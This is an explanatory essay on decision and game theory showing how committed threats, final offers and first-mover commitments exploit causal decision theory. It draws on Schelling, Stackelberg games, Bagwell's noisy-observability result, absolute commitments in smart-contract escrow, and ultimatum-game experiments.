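# Why causal decision theory gives in to committed threats and first-mover demands

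## What is causal decision theory, and what are commitments and threats?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice that philosophers have developed since the 1970s. Its rule is to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Suppose a causal reasoner, an agent who follows this rule, is selling a house and would accept as little as $15,000. A buyer willing to pay up to $20,000 shows her an enforceable bet he has made, under which he forfeits $5,000 to a third party if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. She cannot undo the bet, and $16,000 is better than no sale, so she sells for $16,000.

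The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used this bet to show that the power to constrain an opponent can depend on the power to bind oneself. Just by giving up his freedom to pay more, the buyer gets $4,000 of the $5,000 that he and the seller stood to gain from the sale. He does this without lying or having any more money than before. If the seller had been first to commit, just as firmly, to a price of $19,000, the buyer would have paid it.

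Philosophers disagree about whether the seller's decision rule is defective or the seller is merely in a bad situation. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) argue that such disputes matter outside philosophy because other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code, and so AI systems may often face opponents who know how they choose.

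### How a causal reasoner evaluates an act

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. The probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who does not study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing.

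But an act can also change what the agent should expect without changing anything in the world. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads has evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss does nothing to bring the second about. A causal reasoner ignores evidence of that sort when she compares her options and counts only what each act would bring about. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write her rule as

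$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V \mid do(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x\right]$$

Here $P$ is the agent's probability distribution, $G$ is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, $x$ is what she has observed, and $V$ is the utility of the outcome. "Argmax" picks the act $a$ with the highest expectation. The operator *do*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, defines how the agent evaluates an act. She cuts the arrows that lead into the variable Act, sets it to $a$, and recalculates everything downstream of it. She leaves every other variable as it was, so imagining a different choice never makes her imagine a different past.

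The seller therefore assumes that the sale and her bank balance can vary with her answer, but she holds fixed the bet and the buyer's reasons for making it, even if his main reason was a correct guess about how she would respond. Because she has seen the bet, she conditions on it and gives it probability one.

The philosopher David Lewis put the same idea without an operator. He let each $K_i$ stand for a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present act, and defined

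$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(K_i)\,U(K_i \wedge A)$$

Causal decision theory uses the same weights $P(K_i)$ for every act. Once the seller has read the contract, she gives nearly all the weight to one hypothesis, "if I accept I get $16,000, and if I ask for more there is no sale", so accepting has the higher expected utility.

### Evidential, functional and updateless choice

CDT and its rivals disagree about what an agent should imagine changing when she imagines acting differently. The usual test is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, since their contents are fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. The predictor has usually expected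 this and left the opaque box empty, so the causal reasoner usually gets only $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. EDT's formula uses plain conditioning on Act $=a$ where CDT's uses *do*. Taking one box is good news about its contents, worth $990,000 on average against $11,000 for taking both, so an evidential reasoner takes one. If both boxes are transparent, she takes both, because her choice is no longer evidence about contents she can already see. For the same reason, switching from CDT to EDT doesn't help the house seller. Refusing the bet in front of her would be no evidence that it doesn't exist.

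Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. She applies *do* to that output rather than to her bodily movement. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor worked from an accurate model of her, the prediction changes along with her choice, so she takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the rule to blackmailers who predict their victims. They concede that the theory has a large gap, because nobody yet has a satisfactory method for working out which things in the world depend on a procedure's output in this sense, whereas Pearl supplied one for ordinary causes.

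An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a traveller dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will take him to town only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, a causal or evidential reasoner gains nothing by paying, and the driver can tell this in advance, so she leaves him there. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying is what gets him out of the desert. FDT is updateless, but *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats updatelessness as a separate choice that can be combined with any of the three theories, giving six in all. An updateless version of CDT takes one box in both forms of Newcomb's problem but still betrays an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying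 the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

### Commitments, threats, warnings and promises

A commitment is a step that settles one's future conduct by removing or penalising one's own later options. The house buyer used a penalty, which has to be large enough to deter him. If he values the house at $20,000 and forfeits $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, he would lose by buying at any price above that limit. With a forfeit of only $1,000 he would still gain by paying $18,500, and a seller who knew this could ignore the bet. Schelling pointed out that the seller might also visit the third party, offer a small sum for releasing the buyer, and say that otherwise she will sell at $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. The bet therefore binds only if the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal. An agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot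 meet again for months may be better protected than one with a contract. No such device works unless the other side sees and understands it.

A demand is a set of terms that one party asks another to accept. Most demands leave room for bargaining. When the party making the demand has committed to accept nothing less, it is a final offer, which the other side can only accept or reject.

A threat is a declared intention to harm the target unless the target complies, even though carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. In Schelling's account, the threatener must say he will do something that he would clearly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. An ordinary commitment fixes an action, while a threat fixes a reaction to what the target does. The buyer's bet has the same effect as moving first, but someone who makes a threat wants the target to move first, knowing what punishment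 will follow one of the options.

Schelling called a statement a warning, rather than a threat, if the speaker would have reason to carry out the harm anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is normally giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat. A warning gives the listener true information about the consequences of his act, so he would be foolish to disregard it. Schelling noticed that a threat can become very similar to a warning. If the threatener binds himself before telling the target, he changes his real incentives and then merely reports them, so a causal reasoner treats the committed threat as she would a warning.

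A promise, in the sense Schelling preferred, is a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. A threat usually needs an accompanying promise. If the authorities threaten to hunt a spy without limit, he has no reason to come forward unless they also promise to spare him if he does. Such promises can be hard to make. A kidnapper may want to free his victim, and the victim may be willing to promise silence, but they may find no way to make that promise binding.

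### When a threat is empty

A threat is credible when the target has reason to believe the threatener would carry it out after a refusal. Game theorists test for this by working through the moves in order. In the following game, the target moves first and either pays or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either walks away or does the harm.

| Target | Threatener | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
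|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | No further move | 10 | −10 |
| Refuses | Walks away | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | Does the harm | −5 | −50 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff given what the others do. We can predict what best-responding players will do here by backward induction, which means starting from the last move and working backwards. After a refusal, the threatener will walk away, because walking away yields 0 and carrying out the threat yields −5. The target foresees this and refuses, because refusing yields 0 and giving in yields −10, so the threat is empty.

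In a second pair of strategies, the target pays and the threatener plans to do the harm after any refusal. This pair is a Nash equilibrium because each strategy is a best response to the other. The threatener loses nothing by planning harm that he never has to carry out. But the pair is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a concept Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. Subgame perfection requires the strategies to be best responses to one another in the whole game and also in every part of it that starts from a later move, including parts that the players never reach. In the part that starts after a refusal, the threatener does better by not doing the harm. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces this concern with timing back to Schelling. Game theorists of the 1950s often reduced a game to a single simultaneous choice of complete plans, or to a list of what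 each coalition could secure, and so overlooked who could bind himself, and when.

The outcome changes if the threatener has an earlier move in which he can visibly bind himself to do the harm after a refusal. Once he is bound, the target faces −10 for paying and −50 for refusing, and so pays. The threatener foresees this and binds himself, because he gets 10 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. The threat is now credible, and paying is part of the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the longer game.

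This result doesn't depend on how much the harm would hurt the threatener. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had held in a well-known textbook that a plausible threat must hurt the target more than the person making it. Schelling disagreed because, if the commitment is firm and the target is rational, the harm never happens, so it doesn't matter how much it would hurt the threatener. He allowed that it does matter if the target might refuse by mistake. With the payoffs above, a threatener should be willing to commit as long as the chance of a mistaken refusal is below two in three. If the harm lowered his payoff by 500 instead of 5, he could tolerate a chance of only about 2%.

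### Where causal reasoning and game theory meet

Once a commitment has been made and seen, a causal reasoner does the same thing as a second mover who plays a best response. Both take the committed move as given, compare what their own options lead to, and choose the better one. The charge that CDT gives in to threats depends entirely on this equivalence.

Economists call this situation a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower sees the commitment before moving (*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, 2017). *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) connects this almost directly to CDT by representing the leader's commitment as a *do* intervention that fixes the leader's policy. The follower then faces a single-agent decision problem. In machine learning, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the follower corresponds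 to a fast inner loop of training that optimises against whatever a slower outer loop has set. The follower need not lose. In an example from *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, the leader's commitment leaves neither player worse off than simultaneous play would. In the house buyer's bet and the threat in the table, however, the leader gains at the follower's expense.

The equivalence has limits, because CDT is a theory of individual choice and game theory is a theory of interaction. A causal reasoner acts on her own beliefs, and CDT does not require her to believe that her opponent is rational, or even that he is bound by his commitment. In the game above, a target who gives probability $c$ to the harm following a refusal expects $-50c$ from refusing and $-10$ from paying, so she pays only if $c$ is greater than one in five. She may therefore refuse to pay when she doubts a real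 commitment, or pay when she believes a bluff.

A CDT agent can also move first. If the other side will see what she does, her act causally affects their response, so she takes that response into account. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) calls this first-mover rationality and notes that it requires beliefs about which other parties are agents and what they want. A CDT agent considering a threat would commit to it if she expected the target to give in, and would hold back if she expected a refusal. When the players move simultaneously, neither can see the other commit first, so each must guess what the other will do. In the game of chicken, two drivers speeding towards each other are in this position until one of them visibly throws away the steering wheel.

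Schelling advised anyone who hopes to deter a threat by disbelief or stubbornness to show it before the other side commits. After that, disbelieving the threat or being out of town when it arrives does no good. The house seller could have profited from a reputation for refusing final offers only if the buyer had known of it before signing the bet.

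## How does committing first beat a causal reasoner?

The house buyer gained by giving up some of his options, and Schelling thought that much of bargaining works this way. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he objected to the assumption that wealth, strength and skill in debate always help a negotiator. In his example, a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

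A buyer and a seller may both prefer any price between $15,000 and $20,000 to no sale. Each would give way rather than lose the deal, and each knows the other would too, so neither can hold out convincingly for a particular price. If one of them can no longer give way, that side can hold out, and the other must concede or lose the deal.

### How negotiators tie their own hands

Some tactics commit a party by destroying one of its own options. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who sees this must expect a fight. Schelling compared such moves to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that two people may lose the power to prevent an accident at different moments. Similarly, a negotiator who commits leaves the other side with the last clear chance to prevent a bad outcome.

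In 1957 striking Japanese railway workers stopped nearly 200 trains by sitting down on the tracks. Schelling worked out that an engine driver could respond by setting the throttle to a slow forward speed, climbing down where everyone could see him, and boarding again further along. The strikers would have to move, because he could no longer stop the train. They could defeat this by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but only if they told him before he left the cab.

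A negotiator can also hand the decision to an agent with different incentives. In one of Schelling's examples, the first player goes left or right, and the second player sees this and goes up or down. An agent who makes no move also receives a payoff.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Up | 3 | 5 | 2 |
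| Left | Down | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Up | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Down | 5 | 1 | 0 |

If the second player keeps her decision, she will go up after left and down after right. The first player foresees this and goes right, which leaves her with 1. If she instead irrevocably gives her move to the agent, who prefers up in both cases, the first player gets 3 from left and only 2 from right. He therefore goes left, and she gets 5. Even if she had to pay the agent's 2 out of her winnings, she would keep 3. The same logic explains why an extortionist might employ a sadist to carry out his threats.

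Reputation can also make a commitment credible. Union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. The officials then risk their own positions if they give way, and the management knows it. This tactic needs publicity, since a reputation suffers only if outsiders learn both the original demand and the final settlement. It also favours a party with other negotiations to protect. A union that deals with many plants can say that a concession at one would weaken it at the rest, while a firm with a single plant and a single union cannot make that claim.

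Automatic devices take the decision away from everyone. A bank vault with a time lock gives a robber no reason to threaten the manager. Schelling noted that police officers with numbered, unerasable tickets can protect themselves by writing down a car's licence number before speaking to the driver, who then has nothing to gain from a threat.

Broken communication can help either side. If a couple are arguing by telephone about where to have dinner, one of them can win by announcing where she is going and hanging up. A person who cannot receive messages is also hard to threaten. Schelling advised soldiers facing a riot to avoid eye contact and to act as if they could not tell one rioter from another. The secret ballot similarly makes it pointless to threaten voters, because they cannot prove how they voted.

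If an opponent gets to one of these devices first, a causal reasoner takes the result as given, just as the house seller did.

### Chicken with and without a first move

In the game of chicken, each driver must swerve or go straight. Each cell below gives the first driver's payoff and then the second driver's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
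| **First driver goes straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the drivers choose simultaneously, each does better by swerving when the other goes straight (2 rather than 0) and by going straight when the other swerves (4 rather than 3). There are therefore two equilibria in pure strategies (strategies without randomising), and in each of them one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain by going straight.

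The game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. If the other driver goes straight with probability $p$, swerving is worth $3(1-p)+2p = 3-p$ and going straight is worth $4(1-p) = 4-4p$. These are equal when $p=1/3$, so if both drivers go straight one time in three, neither can do better by changing strategy. Each then has an expected payoff of about 2.67, and they crash one time in nine.

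The payoffs favour neither driver, so something else has to settle who swerves. Myerson describes a similar game in which two people can each claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. Without a shared idea of who owns it, there is an equilibrium in which each claims it 99% of the time and gains nothing on average. If custom assigns the asset to one of them, that person claims it and the other defers.

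A visible commitment can settle the matter without any custom. Suppose the first driver can throw away his steering wheel while the second can still see him and swerve. Backward induction starts with her choice:

1. If she sees that he must go straight, she gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so she swerves.
2. If she sees that he has irrevocably swerved, she gets 3 by swerving and 4 by going straight, so she goes straight.
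3. He therefore expects 4 from committing to go straight and 2 from committing to swerve. He throws away the wheel, and the outcome is 4 for him and 2 for her.

A causal reasoner in the second car follows the first of these steps. Before she saw him get rid of his steering wheel, she would have gone straight if she thought the probability $p$ of him doing the same was less than one-third. Now $p$ is 1 and nothing she does can put the wheel back, so she swerves.

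As with a threat, the first driver runs a risk in case the other side responds by mistake. If he would otherwise expect 2.67, he should commit only when she is more than two-thirds likely to swerve. Learning that she is a causal reasoner with a clear view of his car should make him nearly certain that she will swerve, so it gives him a reason to commit. (If she has thrown away her own wheel at the same moment, they crash.)

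### When leading helps and when it hurts

Chicken with a visible first move is a Stackelberg game. The leader gains if he can commit to a move that, after the other player's best reply, gives him more than he would get from simultaneous play.

Committing first can't beat a causal reasoner in some games, such as matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. When they choose simultaneously, each does best to pick at random, and both expect 0. If the first player has to show his coin before the second chooses, she shows the opposite face and he loses every time. Moving first hurts him because the players' interests are completely opposed and his only protection is being unpredictable.

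He can avoid the loss if he can commit to a random procedure instead of a particular face. If she knows only that he will toss a fair coin, she can't exploit him, and his expected payoff is 0 again. More generally, a leader who can commit to probabilities can choose his strategy from an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The follower's equilibrium reply is still a best reply, so he does at least as well as in that equilibrium, provided that she breaks ties in his favour.

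Committing to probabilities can also let the leader take more from the follower. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* includes a game with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader plays top, because it gives him one more than bottom whatever the follower does. She replies with left, so he gets 2 and she gets 1. If he visibly commits to bottom, she plays right, and they get 3 and 2, so both gain. He does even better by committing to play top half the time. She still plays right, and he expects 3.5 while she expects 1. His best commitment is to play top two-thirds of the time, which makes her indifferent between left and right. If she plays right, he expects about 3.67 and she expects about 0.67, less than the 1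 she gets when he can't commit.

### What makes a commitment work

A player gains by committing first only if he cannot revoke the commitment and the other side sees and understands it before choosing. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides knew each other's limits, the first person to name a price with those words would end the bargaining and win. He thought it remarkable that real people and nations have no such simple, universal way to bind themselves. Most of the ways they have are ambiguous or only occasionally available.

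A binding commitment can fail if the other side commits before learning of it. If two sides bargain by letter and each offer binds its writer once signed, both may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives. Someone known to be unreachable by post may then have the advantage, because the other side's letter cannot deter him.

A commitment the follower never learns about can be worse for the leader than none. In the game above, suppose the leader secretly commits to bottom. The follower still expects top and plays left, so the leader gets 1 instead of 2. (*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* prints 2 for this case, which is the payoff for top.) Earlier work on causal games assumed that an intervention was visible either to every agent or to none. The newer framework lets each agent choose a policy after seeing any subset of the interventions, so it can represent a commitment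 that only some players know about.

The other side must also understand the commitment it sees. Schelling described twenty men held up by a gunman with six bullets. They can make him surrender by threatening to rush him, if they visibly commit to it and promise to spare his life. The threat fails if he understands only a foreign language.

### Does a little noise destroy the advantage?

Real observers make mistakes, and Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first-mover advantage.

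Suppose that in the game with top and bottom, the follower gets a signal of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. In an equilibrium where the leader always plays bottom, she would be certain of his move in advance, so if the signal showed top, she would treat it as an error and still play right. But then the leader could switch to top without changing her reply, and get 4 instead of 3. So always playing bottom cannot be part of an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is top and left, which gives the leader 2, the same as he gets without moving first.

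Noise has a weaker effect in chicken. The outcome in which the leader goes straight and the follower swerves is already an equilibrium of simultaneous play, and it remains one with noise. So does the reverse outcome, in which the leader swerves and the follower goes straight because she is certain that he will swerve and dismisses any sign that he won't. Moving first therefore no longer guarantees the leader the outcome he prefers.

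Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the game above, with a 1% error rate, the leader in this equilibrium plays bottom about 98% of the time. The follower always plays right after a signal of bottom, but only about half the time after a signal of top. Because the leader occasionally plays top, the follower can no longer dismiss that signal as an error. The leader's expected payoff is about 2.99, compared with 3 if the follower could see his move perfectly.

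The equilibrium with no first-mover advantage still exists, so we can't tell from theory alone which equilibrium people will play. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, which differed in the quality of the signal. The results for experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction.

Noise in the signal gives a causal reasoner little protection. Bagwell's follower ignores the signal because she is already certain what the leader has done, but CDT doesn't require that certainty. Suppose the second driver in chicken gets a signal, right 99% of the time, that the other driver must go straight. She should swerve unless, before the signal, she thought it less than about 0.5% likely that the other driver had to go straight.

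### Commitments that respond to other commitments

So far the leader has committed to an action or to a set of probabilities. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies a stronger kind called an absolute commitment, which is irrevocable and can depend on what the other players commit to. Landis and Schwartzbach have in mind smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that their creators cannot control after deployment and that anyone can usually read.

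They illustrate the difference with the letters each new British prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, with orders to follow if a strike has destroyed the government. If an enemy knows that the prime minister has ordered retaliation, it may decide not to attack. But suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the prime minister orders retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack it was supposed to prevent.

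Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if letting the players make such commitments one after another, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. A game is trivially resilient if its equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome. Chicken is not resilient, because a driver who can commit gets 4 for certain. A game in which a threat is not credible until the player making it commits to it is not resilient either.

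With three or more players, someone may be able to threaten the threatener. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, player $i$ forces player $j$ into an outcome that $j$ dislikes by threatening to make things worse. Player $k$ can prevent this by promising, before $i$ commits, to reduce the harm if $i$ carries out the threat. If $k$ commits last, the promise fails because keeping it would leave $k$ worse off, and the others know that $k$ would choose something else. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that adding one more player's commitment in last place cannot make a vulnerable game resilient. They also prove that checking for resilience is computationally intractable in general, although there is an efficient method for two-player games in which each player sees every earlier move.

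They then test two published escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's money until a sale is complete. In the first, both sides pay a deposit, and a buyer who falsely disputes delivery loses hers. Say the item is worth $100 to her, the price is $60 and the deposit is $20. The seller commits to sending a worthless item unless she first commits to disputing delivery whatever arrives. If she refuses, she gets her money back and gains nothing. She therefore complies, because she then receives the item and is $20 ahead even after losing the deposit. An honest sale would have left her $40 ahead. The seller earns no more than he would from an honest sale, so the attack requires a seller who is willing to hurt her when it costs him nothing.

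The attack works only because the buyer can commit too. If she could not bind herself to a false dispute, she would accept the item when it came, and the seller would have nothing to demand. Schelling found a similar case, in which a player's ability to commit lets an opponent force him to do so. The second escrow scheme is resilient because it sends disputes to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who forced a false dispute would risk losing the payment.

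## Why does a causal reasoner accept a minimal offer?

The ultimatum game is the simplest model of a final offer. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide $10 with another player, the responder. If she accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. The house buyer's bet created a game of this kind, in which he and the seller stood to share $5,000 and he offered her $1,000 of it.

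Suppose that both players care only about their own money and that offers come in whole dollars. Backward induction starts with the responder:

1. She sees an offer of $y$. Accepting gives her $y$ and refusing gives her 0, so she accepts any positive offer. If the offer is 0, she has no preference.
2. The proposer foresees this. He keeps $10-y$ of any offer she accepts, so he offers 1. (He might offer 0 if he trusted her to accept it.)

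If the players can divide the money into cents, the same argument leads to an offer of one cent. The responder has already seen the offer, so if she reasons causally, she holds it fixed and compares $y$ with nothing, whatever she thinks of the proposer. The proposer's choice, however, depends on his beliefs about her. If he thinks she might refuse a low offer, he may do better by offering more, even if he is entirely selfish.

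Many other pairs of strategies are Nash equilibria. If the responder plans to accept 5 or more and refuse anything less, the proposer's best response is to offer 5, and she loses nothing by this plan because he never offers less. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that such an equilibrium can support any division of the money. Subgame perfection rules out almost all of these equilibria, for the same reason that it rules out empty threats.

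### Why the last word matters

The proposer's power comes from being unable to revise his offer. After a refusal, he would rather offer 4 and keep 6 than get nothing. If he could make a new offer, the responder might turn down 1 in the hope of getting more. The rules of the game prevent this, so her refusal ends the bargaining. (Extra rounds would not help her in theory if he still made the last offer and both knew which one was last. She would accept 1 at that point, and he would have no reason to offer more before then.)

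She does better if she can make a counter-offer. Suppose the $10 shrinks to $2.50 after she refuses, and she then makes the final offer. He would accept one cent, leaving her with $2.49. She will therefore refuse anything below $2.49 in the first round, so he has to offer about that much. If the money shrank only to $9, the same reasoning would give her almost $9 of the original $10.

Like the house seller, she can gain by committing first. If the proposer learns in time that she is bound to refuse anything below $9, he offers $9. But Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* notes that if he has already bound himself to offer $1, they both get nothing.

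### What people do

Human responders often refuse low offers. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first ultimatum experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. People in earlier bargaining experiments usually talked face to face, and Güth wanted a simpler test without the effects of looks, signals or prior acquaintance. In each of 21 pairs, a proposer divided between 4 and 10 German marks. Falk reports in *Bargaining experiments* that proposers offered 37% on average and seven offered half. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

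Later experiments produced similar results. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers covering 25 countries. The average offer was 40% of the money, and responders refused 16% of offers. Refusal depends strongly on the size of the offer. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept 40–50%, while acceptance rates fall quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. A selfish proposer who knew this would offer 40% or half.

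Much of the proposers' generosity seems to come from fear of refusal. Falk describes an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which the responder could not refuse. When real money was at stake, the most common offer was nothing. Bolton and Zwick let responders refuse, but a refusal cost the proposer nothing. In the last five rounds of their experiment, every offer was the one that backward induction predicts for selfish players.

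People also don't appear to carry out the full backward induction. Güth and Tietz ran two-round games in which the responder could make a counter-offer after the money had shrunk to either a tenth or nine-tenths. Selfish players should have first offered about 10% in the first version and 90% in the second. The average first offers were 24% and 30%. When the participants played again with roles reversed, these rose to 33% and 41%, closer to an equal split.

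The sums in most of these experiments were small. In the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, the median sum was $10, so refusing a low offer cost a responder only a dollar or two. Some people will give up more. Falk reports an American experiment with $100 in which responders refused offers of up to $30. In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) varied the sum by a factor of 1,000 in Indian villages, up to roughly a year's income. Because few proposers make low offers when a lot of money is at stake, the experimenters designed the game to encourage such offers. According to a summary of the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, responders still refused more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was about a month's income. At a year's income, they refused only one of 24, although proposers offered a smaller share than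 at any other level.

### Why refusal is compatible with causal reasoning

These experiments show that many people care about more than their own money. This doesn't mean that they reject CDT, which specifies how an agent should pursue her aims but not what those aims should be. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, make the same point about game theory, whose axioms allow a player to care about the whole outcome, not just her own part.

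Suppose a responder values each dollar she gets at 1 and loses 0.5 for every dollar by which the proposer gets more than she does. If he offers her 2 and keeps 8, accepting is worth $2 - 0.5 \times 6 = -1$ to her and refusing is worth 0, so a causal reasoner with these preferences refuses. She accepts an offer of 3, which is worth $3 - 0.5 \times 4 = 1$. Proposers who know this will offer her at least 2.50, so her dislike of unequal treatment protects her as well as a commitment would.

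In this example, multiplying all the sums by 1,000 would not change the decision, because the value of the money and the dislike of inequality would grow by the same factor. But people in the Indian villages refused less often as the stakes rose, so their dislike of an unfair division must have grown more slowly than the value they placed on the money.

Van Damme and colleagues note that responders are also more likely to accept 1 out of 10 if chance determined the division, or if the rules forced the proposer to make an unfair offer. This could mean that people resent being treated unfairly on purpose. But someone who refused low offers as a policy, in order to influence proposers, would behave the same way, because the policy can't influence a lottery or a proposer who has no choice. We would need to know what responders want, as well as what they choose, to tell whether any of them depart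 from CDT.

An agent that cares only about money, or only about some other goal that money serves, has no sense of fairness that would make it reject a low offer. If it reasons causally and has made no prior commitment, it accepts the dollar.

### Refusing in proportion to the unfairness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed functional decision theory with Soares, suggested a policy for responders that doesn't depend on resentment. The responder accepts any offer that gives her at least a fair share, and accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing on average by making it.

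If the fair share is 5 and the proposer offers $q$, he keeps $10-q$ when she accepts. His expected gain is less than 5 if she accepts with a probability $p$ that satisfies

$$p(10-q)<5, \quad \text{so} \quad p<\frac{5}{10-q}$$

When he keeps 8, she should accept with a probability just under 5/8. Arbital gets "just under" by raising the fraction to the power 1.01, which gives these results:

| Proposer keeps | Offer | Chance she accepts | Proposer's expected gain | Responder's expected gain |
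|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 3 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 2 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 |

The responder could also deter low offers by refusing everything below $5, but then a small disagreement about fairness would prevent a deal. If she thought $5 was a fair offer and the proposer thought $4.99 was, they would both get nothing. Under the graded policy, a proposer who believes he deserves $5.50 still gets a deal about 91% of the time. Human responders are much stricter than this policy, refusing nearly all offers as low as 1 out of 10.

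A causal reasoner won't follow this policy once she has received an offer. If the offer is 2, accepting it gives her 2 for certain, while accepting with 62% probability gives her only 1.24 on average. To follow the policy, she would have to bind herself to it in advance. An agent using functional decision theory follows it without binding herself if the proposer predicted her accurately, because she considers how her policy affects his offer.

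### What the policy depends on

Graded refusal raises the responder's share only if the proposer observes or predicts it. Suppose some proposers can do this and make the best offer against her policy, while the rest offer 1 to everyone. Always accepting gets her 1 from both groups. The graded policy gets her 5 from the first group and an average of 0.55 from the second, so it does better overall if more than about 10% of proposers can predict her. This threshold is fairly low, but it applies to a policy chosen before any offer arrives. A responder who already knows that her proposer belongs to the second group loses 0.45 on average by using the graded policy.

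The graded policy deters low offers only if the proposer also expects few other responders to accept anything. He may not be able to tell which kind of responder he faces. Offering 5 gets him 5 for certain, while keeping 8 gets him 8 from someone who accepts anything and an average of 4.98 from someone using the graded policy. Keeping 8 is therefore better if more than about 0.8% of responders accept anything. Arbital raises the same concern about blackmail, where a small penalty from one target may not outweigh the chance of success with others. A responder can make the penalty larger. If she accepted an offer of 2 only half the time, keeping 8 would be better only if more than 25% of responders accepted anything, and if she always refused it, only if more than 62.5% did. But with a larger penalty, honest disagreements about fairness destroy more deals.

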